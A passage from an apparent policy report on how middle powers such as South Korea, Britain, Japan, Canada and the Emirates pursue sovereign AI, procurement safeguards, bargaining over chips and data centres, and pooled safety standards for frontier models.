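**South Korea** has one of the largest. A group led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained A.X K1 under a government programme and published its weights. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion at a time, and it learned from about 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its main training run took:

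6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a fiftieth of the American threshold for frontier models. The run used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, which is 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours. Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* reports that Britain values 160,000 chip-hours on its public machines at £500,000, or about £3 each. At that rate, the Korean run would have cost roughly £6 million to £8 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. South Korea gained a say over how its own model was built, but not over the American models its companies also use.

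**Switzerland** also trained its Apertus model from scratch. The canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the result translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models. The task required only a competent model that the canton could run without sending the documents to a foreign company, so Apertus is a good substitute for a frontier model in this case.

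India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Its government supports Sarvam, whose models work in Indian languages and are already used in health and education, and presented another model, Param2, at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski say India aims to build useful AI for its own population rather than match the frontier. India still relies on foreign chips and money, including a supercomputer that the Emirates financed. Chile has taken a similar path with its own model project, Latam-GPT.

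The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, more than Leicht's project would cost in a year. It produced the Falcon family of open-weight models and agreed a framework with the United States for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the American company Oracle operates it. This keeps government data in the country but does not protect the service from US government decisions. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) finds the same division in American export plans, under which partner countries decide how to configure and use AI while the United States keeps control of the chips, frontier models and cloud services they rely on.

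**The European Union** has concentrated on computing power. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, partly for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski counted four or five planned sites. Even five would hold only about 500,000 chips, a sixth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. Leicht did not expect any to open before 2028. The gigafactories have not yet given Europe any say over a frontier model. They could support one later if governments reserved most of the chips for a single developer, but that would leave few for the universities and companies that also want them.

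### Britain's mixture of investments

Britain's public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second) in the year after January 2025. Much of this comes from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that cost the government £225 million, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. If the machines averaged 20 to 40 per cent of their rated speed, together they would take roughly five to nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold. Britain could probably train one model at that threshold, but no one else could use the machines during that time.

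The government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund invests in start-ups instead. It offers companies £1 million to £10 million and up to a million chip-hours, according to its website, *Backing British AI Startups*. The UK government announced the first investment, in the computing firm Callosum, along with supercomputer time for six other start-ups. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) also lists Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines, and Ineffable Intelligence, which is working on new learning algorithms. A breakthrough in learning methods might let a small company catch up, though Leicht thinks the developers with the most computing power would probably make it first.

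In November the fund joined a round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a British designer of AI chips. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) does not give the size of the government's stake. The round valued Fractile at over £5 billion, so a £10 million investment would buy less than 0.2 per cent of the company. The fund may help Fractile grow in Britain, but a stake of that size would give ministers very little control.

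The fund's most direct attempt at a national model is Lumen Sovereign. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Cosine, a London start-up, plans to train it from scratch on Isambard-AI and have it ready by the end of 2026. Banks, telecoms companies and defence firms are helping to set its security requirements, and they could run it on their own machines. Cosine's description of it as a frontier model is doubtful, because a million chip-hours at the rate of the Korean training run would provide only about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American threshold.

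Cosine and other companies want much more public money, at least £20 billion over five years, according to ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. They would presumably receive some of it. The autumn budget gave the fund another £60 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The trade association techUK, in *Budget Bytes* (2026), counts £140 million for sovereign AI as a whole and more than £415 million for AI security.

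The security money includes an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which may give Britain more influence over frontier models than its investments in start-ups do. If the institute's testers find a fault in a model before release, the developer can fix it for every customer, though Britain cannot require the developer to do so.

### Mistral and Cohere

France and Canada already have the kind of domestic AI company that many of these programmes are meant to create, in Mistral and Cohere respectively. Mistral also has influence abroad, since its models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common starting point for other countries' projects. A government that funds such a company can attach conditions, including on safety.

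Leicht values both companies for their staff but does not think more support would take them to the frontier. He would move their teams into his project and discard the companies' structures, because he doubts that the best researchers would join companies they consider failures. Stanford HAI puts all of France's public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024 at $320 million, which would pay for less than one day of Leicht's project.

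## The case for using public and defence procurement

When a government buys AI for its hospitals, tax offices or armed forces, it can attach conditions to the purchase, as it can to a grant. Some writers want governments to use this buying, known as procurement, to obtain promises that they could not require of foreign firms by law.

Suppose Chile's health ministry buys the record-summarising tool for every public hospital. Chile could hardly enforce a statute requiring the Californian developer to report dangerous faults, but the ministry can write that duty into the contract as a condition of the sale. If the supplier breaks the contract, the ministry can withhold payments it hasn't yet made instead of trying to collect a fine in California.

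For most governments, a contract may be the only enforceable way to get developers to report serious AI incidents. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only EU law requires developers to report them.

### What a buyer can ask for

A buyer could ask for any of these terms, though each has a weakness.

| Term | What the supplier promises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before acceptance | The tool will pass agreed tests before the ministry pays in full | Tests cannot cover every way doctors will use the tool |
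| Audit rights | The ministry's experts may inspect records and systems | The supplier may not have the developer's records |
| Incident notice | It will report serious faults by a deadline, including faults that other customers find | The supplier may not hear about faults elsewhere |
| Hosting on government hardware | The model will run on machines the ministry controls | The ministry needs machines and skilled staff |
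| Guaranteed continuity | The service will run for a fixed period | Compensation does not keep a ward running |
| A copy of the weights | The ministry can run the model if the supplier fails or leaves | The weights are a closed developer's most valuable secret |
| Limits on changes | No new version will reach hospitals until the ministry has tested it | The old version may have faults that the new one corrects |

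The last term matters most when hospitals use a model over the internet, because the developer can change the model at any time and a tool that passed its tests may then behave differently. A sensible contract would give the ministry several weeks to test each new version beside the old one, with an exception for urgent security repairs.

A developer that sells only access to its model will rarely hand over the weights. But it might agree to leave a copy with an independent third party, which would release it to the ministry only if the developer went bankrupt or stopped the service. Software buyers have long used this arrangement, called escrow, for source code. With an open-weight model such as Mistral's Large 4, the ministry can download a copy and pay for support.

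A contract binds only the parties who sign it. The Chilean ministry's contract is with the software firm in Singapore, and the Californian developer has promised the ministry nothing. The ministry would have to insist that the Singapore firm obtain matching promises from the developer, but that firm may itself be a small customer on the developer's standard terms.

The money at stake also limits what the ministry can enforce. If the ministry pays $10 million for the tool and holds back 20 per cent until it passes its tests, the supplier has $2 million to lose. The supplier would probably spend $500,000 to fix a fault, but it might give up the $2 million if the repair cost $5 million.

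Finally, the contract covers only what the ministry buys. It gives no audit rights to a private clinic in Santiago and does not bind a criminal who uses the same model. Other users benefit only if the developer responds by correcting the model itself.

### Japan's purchasing guideline

Japan has written many of these terms into standing instructions for its officials. They appear in *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026) from the Digital Agency, which oversees the national government's computer systems. The guideline's second version took effect on 1 September.

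The guideline directly binds only officials. The Digital Agency tells them to secure suppliers' cooperation through tenders, contracts and supervision. A company that ignores the conditions breaks no law, but it may lose the sale. This gives companies a practical reason to treat ministry guidance as an order, a habit that a Japanese expert described to Schwab and colleagues. The government is also a large customer. About 90 per cent of its agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, according to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027*.

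Officials first decide how risky a proposed use is by considering whether an error could do serious harm, who will use the system, and whether a person will check its answers. Even within a single ministry, an automatic email reply counts as high-risk if no official reads it first. A search tool that directs people to the right government form can be low-risk. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, who reports probable high-risk projects to a central advisory board.

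The tender checklist has 33 requirements. Ryuta Hamamoto, who works for a Japanese company that sells AI services, counts 20 that apply to nearly every purchase, six optional ones that can earn a bidder extra credit, and seven that apply only in certain cases, such as when a system handles personal data. In *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* (2026), Hamamoto is most struck by the rules on changing supplier. A bidder must be able to name the exact version of the model it uses and design the system so that the ministry can move to another. Offering a choice of several models is optional.

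Some requirements concern the same dangers as the laws on frontier developers. Bidders must limit output that would help with crime or terrorism, and the checklist suggests testing the system with requests related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Officials must test a system before its release and check it again after a major update to the model. Under the guideline, they should also consider contract terms that let them obtain data from the supplier and carry out an audit after an incident.

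Officials may drop or change these requirements to suit the project, and the suggested tests are only examples. The guideline also states that a supplier often cannot guarantee a given level of accuracy, because the result depends on a model that someone else trained. In that case, it recommends a contract for continued technical help.

The guideline also covers purchases that leave no room for negotiation. If a ministry uses a public service by accepting the company's standard terms, officials must in principle keep confidential information out of it. If they need terms that the standard agreement lacks, they should consider negotiating a separate contract. Chile could copy this rule at almost no cost.

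Japan's system is weaker at informing the public. Ministries report AI incidents to the advisory board, but Schwab and colleagues point out that reporting within the state creates no accountability outside government. The survey that MLex describes found no reported incidents among the agencies using generative AI. The systems may have worked well, or officials may not have recognised or reported the failures.

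### Reciprocal purchasing among allies

Japan's guideline affects how ministries buy AI, whereas *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, deals more with which suppliers they buy it from. It proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and other allies commit a fixed share of their purchases, in certain categories and over a set period, to a common market. European suppliers could compete for Japanese and Korean contracts, and vice versa. Defence, telecommunications, robotics and critical infrastructure would come first.

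The argument rests on how much governments already spend. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6 per cent of the EU's GDP. If they committed 1 per cent of that to the scheme, the sum would be:

1% × €2 trillion = €20 billion a year

That is twice the public money on offer in the EU's July 2026 tender for AI gigafactories. Much of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, so redirecting even 1 per cent would be ambitious. But the money is already in governments' budgets, and they would not need every EU member to approve new borrowing.

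A binding order also helps a company more than a vague promise of support, because the company can borrow against a signed contract and start building before it has other customers. Brookings draws a comparison with Airbus, which had launch orders and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X, a European project to build shared cloud infrastructure, had a standards association, little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

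The proposal must also comply with trade law. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and EU rules limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers. Brookings recommends that governments use the security exceptions and set conditions on security, performance and reciprocity, rather than exclude companies by nationality alone. A court would probably look at how the rules worked in practice, so a security condition that no American company could meet would be open to legal challenge. The United States might also retaliate by placing conditions on chip exports.

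The scheme would give its members little control over frontier models. It concentrates on AI in factories, hospitals, power grids and other physical systems, where American companies are less dominant, and it would let members adapt American or Chinese open-weight models when that was cheaper. Members would gain more control over how those systems work and who operates them, but developers abroad would still decide how to train the underlying models.

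### Why military purchases are different

Military buyers often cannot rely on an AI statute. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Japan's purchasing guideline excludes systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information. Armed forces must still obey the laws of war and their own orders, but duties to test an AI system, report its failures and allow inspections may exist only if the defence ministry writes them into the contract.

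The EU AI Act's defence exemption covers AI systems, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models apply separately. If a French firm builds a targeting aid on a model that is also sold to banks, the targeting aid is exempt, but the model's developer still has its ordinary duties. The army therefore benefits indirectly from civilian regulation. A model that a company trained only for an army might never come under those duties.

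Outsiders can rarely check what a defence ministry has asked for, because its rules and contracts are often secret. A hospital patient may be able to find out which AI tool a ministry bought and complain about it, but a soldier or a civilian near the target usually cannot. The defence ministry has to act as both customer and regulator, though it may want the system quickly and with few restrictions.

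**Secrecy also limits which companies can supply the armed forces.** Secret plans cannot go through an ordinary online service, so the model has to run on machines that the ministry controls or in a specially approved data centre, and the supplier's engineers need security clearance. An American developer may not want to install its best model on a foreign military network, where it could not watch for misuse or easily stop someone from copying the weights. Copying is less of a concern for developers of open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

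Foreign governments may still have legal claims to data held in a data centre in the buyer's own country. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, notes that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide data they store abroad. The Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that such claims put the country's control over its data at risk. For secret work, a buyer therefore has to consider who operates the data centre as well as where it is.

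Security rules for defence procurement favour domestic firms. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that lets the forces use its models on French infrastructure. But when only one or two companies can meet the rules, a ministry loses much of its bargaining power and may have to accept a high price or a weaker model.

If a ministry runs a model on an isolated network, no one abroad can switch it off, but the developer cannot correct it remotely either. Each update has to pass the ministry's security checks, so soldiers may use an old version for months. The ministry therefore needs engineers who can test and update models, and the contract should require the supplier to train them.

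**Defence budgets are large enough to support a domestic firm.** Canada's latest federal budget set aside nearly £43.4 billion for defence over five years. Only part of that will pay for AI. If the share were 1 per cent, the armed forces would spend:

1% × £43.4 billion ÷ 5 years ≈ £87 million a year

A Canadian company with revenue of £150 million a year would increase its revenue by more than half if it won all of that work. A contract lasting several years would help it hire staff and borrow money, and the ministry could ask for a lot in return, including a copy of the model weights. But the company would come to depend on the armed forces, and might neglect the civil products that other parts of government need.

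Britain has a similar interest but does not plan to build everything at home. Its Strategic Defence Review of 2025 treats advanced AI as essential to its future forces. Chatham House judges an entirely British supply to be economically and practically unrealistic. The government's AI plan distinguishes computing power that is publicly owned or allocated, privately owned in Britain, and supplied by partners abroad. A defence ministry could use these categories in its contracts, keeping its most secret work on public machines and sending routine work elsewhere.

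### A joint British and Canadian programme

Britain and Canada could buy more together than either could alone. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary by three guest authors for a London defence institute, proposes a partnership with five parts:

- a jointly funded accelerator for defence AI;
- shared purchasing, standards and checks on suppliers;
- joint testing and evaluation;
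- shared testbeds and war games for military systems;
- exchanges of skilled staff, with a new visa scheme.

In the commentary, "deployment" means use. The commentary argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most purposes if an organisation uses it well. It makes an exception for some military tasks, where a system milliseconds faster than the enemy's may matter. This argument is reasonable for logistics or training but less reassuring for cyber defence, where the attacker may have the better model.

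The accelerator would pay for systems that the armed forces could use rather than open-ended studies. Britain and NATO already have defence innovation programmes, but these cover a much wider range of work. The new fund would support risky projects and specialised equipment that private investors avoid because the likely profits are too small.

Shared standards could make more difference than the fund. A company that passed the tests in one country could sell in both, which would save it money. The two governments could also refuse to buy from a supplier that failed. Joint contracts could make up for the AI Security Institute's lack of legal power by requiring a test by the institute. A developer that wanted the work would then have to submit its model, and might have to correct it before winning the contract.

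The two forces would also test systems together in realistic exercises covering intelligence, surveillance, logistics, cyber operations and command. A laboratory test might show that a model summarises reports accurately, but an exercise could show whether tired officers trust a wrong summary when messages arrive late or an enemy has planted false ones. Under RUSI's proposal, the results would influence later purchases, so that a system that fails in an exercise does not go to the whole force.

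The commentary proposes starting with two countries and later inviting allies in Europe and Asia. A small group can agree faster but has less to spend. The commentary gives no budget for the accelerator, and it acknowledges that the two countries' forces may not be able to share every military system. Each country would also have to give up some freedom to favour its own companies, and favouring them is often why governments spend defence money at home.

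### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even the Pentagon, a far larger customer than Britain and Canada combined, could not get everything it wanted from an AI developer. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, which Anthropic refused in February 2026.

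The defence secretary then moved to bar Anthropic from military supply chains, and the company challenged the decision in court. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could therefore replace its supplier but could not make Anthropic give up terms the company considered essential.

The Pentagon's strongest threat was a ban that would also affect Anthropic's dealings with other military contractors. That could cost Anthropic far more than the $200 million contract, which it could afford to lose. The Pentagon could make this threat because so many American companies work for it. Chile's defence ministry could bar its own contractors from using Anthropic's models, but the lost sales would hardly affect the company.

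The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is only partly a guide to what a safety-minded buyer could achieve. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, and Anthropic objected on principle. A ministry that asked for more testing or faster incident reports would mostly be asking the developer to spend money, and companies are more willing to compromise over money. But the dispute does show a weakness in using procurement to make AI safer, because the terms depend on what the buyer wants, and in this case the supplier defended the restrictions.

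Where the model runs also matters. If the armed forces use it through the developer's own service, the developer may be able to detect a forbidden use and stop it. On an isolated military network, the developer has to trust the customer. A government that insists on hosting the model itself gains protection against interruption but removes one of the few outside checks on its conduct.

### What one contract is worth

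Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power. The entire Pentagon contract, at its maximum value, would cover about five days of that bill:

$200 million ÷ $1.25 billion a month = 0.16 months

Revenue is a better measure of a buyer's influence. Suppose a leading developer takes in $20 billion a year, a cautious figure for a company of Anthropic's size, and a domestic AI firm takes in $200 million. The purchases below are also illustrative, and the last two use the shares of spending assumed earlier.

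| Annual purchase | Share of the leading developer's revenue | Share of the domestic firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million by Chile's health ministry | 0.05% | 5% |
| $200 million, if the Pentagon spent its maximum in one year | 1% | 100% |
| About $115 million, or 1% of Canada's planned defence spending | 0.6% | 58% |
| About $23 billion, or 1% of public purchasing in the EU | 115% | 115 times its revenue |

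Chile's health ministry would be an important customer for the domestic firm but a negligible one for the leading developer. It should therefore ask the leading developer for things it can easily provide, such as the exact version of the model, notice before each change, and copies of incident reports that the developer already writes for other governments. A request for the weights or a specially trained model would probably end the negotiations, though a smaller firm might agree to both.

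The EU figure is large enough to change even a leading developer's plans, but the money is split among thousands of ministries, cities, hospitals and other bodies, each with its own budget and needs. A developer could refuse one city's terms and still sell to the next, unless the buyers had agreed to demand the same terms.

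## The case for bargaining and joint action

Chile's health ministry is too small a customer to get much from a leading developer, but the country has other things to offer, including copper, lithium and sites for data centres. Supporters of bargaining want governments to offer what the AI powers need in exchange for secure access to models and some say over their safety.

The value of such a trade depends on how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives. If open-weight models stay close behind, a country that loses access can switch to one of them. If a few American companies pull far ahead, the US government will have more reason to restrict exports, and other countries will lose more if it does. Winter-Levy (2026) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that a hard-to-replace position in the supply chain is useful in almost any future, and most useful if American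 companies pull far ahead.

### Hosting data centres

The United Arab Emirates has made the best-known bargain of this kind. Under President Biden, the US government sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on imports of advanced chips. Most governments hardly reacted, but the Emirates, which had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, negotiated. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that the Trump administration's immediate reason for withdrawing the tiers was a deal with the Emirates that the old rules would have blocked.

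The Emirates offered capital, energy and a site for the 5-gigawatt campus, and accepted American export conditions and limits on their cooperation with China. In return, the United States let them import the chips. The Emirates also gained access to advanced models and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. The finished campus would have about as much power as Leicht thinks a frontier project needs, but hosting it would not give the Emirates a say over how American developers train their models.

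Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates were in no position to ask for much more, because even the chip exports were contentious in Washington. He thinks other countries could now ask for "access parity". A country would offer a developer a gigawatt of computing power within one to two years, and the developer would promise to sell that country every model it sells to American businesses. Developers are short of computing power for inference and face opposition to data centres at home, so they have reasons to agree. No government had obtained such a promise when he spoke in mid-2026.

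Leicht would rather governments sign deals with developers than with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into a technology deal. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble when American negotiators brought up food safety standards. A developer that had invested billions of dollars in a foreign data centre would also have a reason to lobby for the host country. But developers can back out too. OpenAI pulled back from its part of the British plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

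His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that developers would be powerless if the US government ordered them to stop. Leicht replied that the June 2026 shutdown would not have broken a promise of parity, because Americans lost access as well. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from its foreign users. With a working nationality check, it could have kept serving Americans, and the hosts would have lost the parity they had bargained for.

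Parity with American businesses would also not cover models that developers withhold from the public. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). It later added governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, but the US government ordered it to end their access less than two weeks after the announcement. Leicht thinks countries that want this kind of access will have to meet American security standards, including on their companies' ties to China.

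### ASML's machines and Taiwan's factories

The Dutch company ASML makes machines that print circuits onto silicon. Its most advanced type uses extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print finer patterns than the 193-nanometre light used in its older machines. No other company makes extreme ultraviolet machines, and ASML produces only about 70 a year.

In theory, this gives the Netherlands enormous power over AI. If it blocked exports, chipmakers could not expand production of the most advanced chips. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who work alongside customers' machines might also disrupt existing factories. A commentary from Bond University in Australia suggests that even a milder threat, hinting that the Netherlands might relax its limits on ASML's sales to China, would strengthen the Dutch position with Washington.

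Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this idea in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials. The interviews covered the 2022 to 2024 talks, in which the United States pressed the Dutch to stop selling some of the older machines to China. At first sight, the Dutch did well. The United States restricted its own equipment makers first, which an American official called a "down payment". The Dutch controls came months later, and China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29 per cent in 2023.

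The interviews gave a less flattering account. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some export licences after the Americans complained about the volume of shipments. Washington could have imposed the controls itself, and several American officials wished they had moved faster. Most had wanted to preserve the alliance, and none of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting.

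This is only one case, and the Dutch never threatened to cut off American customers, so the officials had little reason to fear it. But it is hard to see how the Netherlands could make such a threat believable. Leicht says using this kind of leverage would be "economically suicidal". Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, reports that less than 1 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe. Nearly all its sales are in Asia and the United States, so an export ban would destroy the company before it stopped American AI.

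The machines also depend on American parts. An ASML division in San Diego builds the light source. The foreign direct product rule lets the US government control goods made abroad with American technology. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on sales to China. If they refused, the bill would extend the rule to any machine with even one American component. The Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill, which suggests that the Netherlands has less leverage than the United States.

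Washington can retaliate outside the chip industry as well. According to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, the US government even put its support for Ukraine on the table in 2023. Dylan concludes that a country has real leverage only if:

- the leading power cannot easily replace what it supplies;
- a cut-off would hurt the leading power more than the country itself;
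- the country can withstand retaliation for long enough.

The Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition.

Taiwan faces a more dangerous version of the same problem. American chip designers such as Nvidia depend on TSMC's factories, and Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, notes that American and European efforts to attract TSMC's plants have shown how hard Taiwan's conditions are to reproduce. But Taiwan relies on American support against China. If it stopped supplying American companies, it would lose its best customers and antagonise its main protector. TSMC is therefore more useful to Taiwan as a reason for the United States to defend the island than as a means of putting pressure on it.

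Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a threat may also work only once, because customers start looking for other suppliers. A supplier would probably gain more by staying reliable and asking for something in return. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that countries exchange their specialised products for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. It also recommends that governments be able to block foreign takeovers of the companies that make these products, and cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind for more than $500 million as a cautionary example.

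### Britain's testing expertise

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to test models before release, so it relies on agreements with OpenAI and other developers. Britain gets early warning of what the models can do, and the developers get skilled testers who may find a fault before criminals do. A favourable result is also more convincing from a government body than from the company itself.

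In April 2026 the institute evaluated Mythos, an Anthropic model that was not available to the public, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Reuters that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Britain could offer its allies methods and findings that few of them could produce alone.

After a bad result, the institute can ask the developer to fix the model, warn the parts of government at risk, or publish what it found. It cannot delay the release or impose a fine. Publication may embarrass the company into acting, but a company that felt badly treated could refuse to submit its next model. Mythos put little strain on this relationship, because Anthropic had already decided the model was too dangerous for general release.

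The campaign group ControlAI wants to give such institutes legal powers. Under ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, they would license developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and could revoke a licence or order a company to delete a model. Data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would also need a licence. That limit is very low, since one at exactly that speed would take more than three years to train a model at the proposed threshold:

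10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.2 years

About twenty of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would reach the licensing threshold at their rated eight-bit speed. A ministry that ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the recommended 64 chips might therefore need a licence meant for the AI industry's suppliers.

Britain could not easily enforce a licensing law abroad, and it might lose some of the access that developers now give it voluntarily. The government is considering a narrower law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

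Testing could also be useful to the great powers. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's claims about AI, so capable countries between the two, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, could gain influence by auditing and certifying systems. Both sides would need to trust the country doing the testing, and a close American ally such as Britain would struggle to persuade China that its tests were impartial.

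### Access agreements with one power or several

A country with nothing indispensable to sell may still commit to American or Chinese AI. Chatham House calls this aligning, and considers it rational for states with serious security threats, few technical experts or an existing alliance. These states get advanced technology quickly without paying for the research. The Emirates aligned too, but had more money and energy to bargain with than most countries have.

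An aligned country may have to accept its partner's standards and give up technology from the rival bloc. It also has little protection if the partner's priorities change. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access for years. To make the bet safer, it advises governments to:

- write down each side's obligations, what access it guarantees, who controls the data, and when either side may suspend the arrangement;
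- keep enough engineers at home to monitor and evaluate the foreign systems, and to preserve a way out if the terms get worse;
- demand investment, access or technology at the moment of alignment, before giving away the assets that make them attractive.

If Chile signed such an agreement, its hospitals might get several weeks' notice before a suspension, but no court could easily force the US government to honour it. Participants in the workshop behind the Stanford paper doubted American assurances for this reason. They thought that without trust, assurances mattered less than each side's ability to hurt the other.

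Chatham House also describes hedging, in which a country combines systems from several suppliers and builds its own only where independence is essential. Japan, for instance, uses American chips and cloud services but invests in Japanese-language models for government. Hedging takes a lot of expertise, and mixing American and Chinese technology may make both powers suspicious.

Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, wants governments to negotiate national framework agreements with developers. An agreement would set out what the government itself receives and guarantee basic terms for private companies' contracts. Ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable for this purpose, because young companies keep changing their prices and products. He recommends different protection against three dangers:

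| Danger | What might happen | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises | A developer charges more once its customers depend on it | Software that can switch between models |
| Reduced supply | Exporters keep scarce computing power for their own needs | Providers in several places, and some domestic computing power |
| A complete cut-off | The exporting country ends access | Secure domestic systems for national security, and an ally's weaker model as a fallback |

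Software that can switch between models is the cheapest protection, and Chile could require it without anyone's permission. Reduced supply is harder to deal with, because a country cannot store AI capability the way it stores oil. Leicht accepts that no affordable plan removes the danger of a cut-off. In February 2026, he thought a cut-off was a last resort because it would badly damage the exporter's reputation. The US government imposed one four months later, but only for a few weeks.

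These agreements mostly secure supply and give the importing country little say over safety. In the bargain the Stanford paper discusses, the importing country makes the safety commitments and the United States provides access in return. Forethought, a research organisation, has a more ambitious plan, in which middle powers would first insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. They would then use the economic and military strength they had preserved to ensure that any superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) refuses to help the United States or China dominate them. They could put little trust in a promise about how a model behaves unless their own experts could check it.

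### Pooled markets

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has warned that "when we negotiate bilaterally with a hegemon, we negotiate from weakness", in a speech quoted by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Besides building models or buying AI together, countries can combine their markets and set common conditions for entry. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose this in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Under their proposal, developers would have to pass tests before release and accept independent audits to sell in countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members.

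Suppose twenty countries the size of Chile each bring a developer €40 million a year, and their safety rule would cost it €100 million a year. No country could enforce the rule alone, but together they could threaten a much larger loss:

20 × €40 million = €800 million a year

The developer would comply, and it would still do so if seventeen members left, because the remaining three would be worth €120 million. Each member can therefore leave without changing the outcome. If the developer sells the same model everywhere, the deserter still gets the safer version, and it may collect a reward for leaving as well. If the rule cost €700 million a year, the developer would give up on the group as soon as three members left:

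17 × €40 million = €680 million a year

An expensive rule would be much easier to defeat, since the developer or the US government would have to win over only three countries, and could offer them a data centre, a trade concession or early access to a model like Mythos. According to the Stanford paper, Washington might use such bilateral deals to break up a bloc of independent AI users. American technology companies already oppose regulation one country at a time. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites 260 complaints from ten industry groups to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries.

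The European Union has largely solved this problem for market access. Germany cannot exempt itself from the AI Act in exchange for a data centre, although member states can still press the EU to weaken the law. But export controls remain a national responsibility, which is why the Netherlands faced US pressure over ASML without much help from its neighbours. A looser group of countries could make members less likely to defect by starting with requirements that are easy to meet, such as sharing the test results that developers already prepare for the EU.

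### A common position on safety

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks developers to accept mandatory tests and independent evaluation before they release a model. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and explore a new institution under the United Nations that could verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose leaders signed. The first 22 signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France. The total had passed 30 by the end of October.

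Countries have little reason to leave the group, because the call does not bind them. A government can sign it and still buy an untested model. Supporters hope the call will lead to a firmer commitment, perhaps at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Chatham House (2026), in a report on international coordination, doubts that countries will reach any agreement before a crisis. It thinks the United States and China put national advantage first, and advises governments to prepare now the proposals they would make after a disaster.

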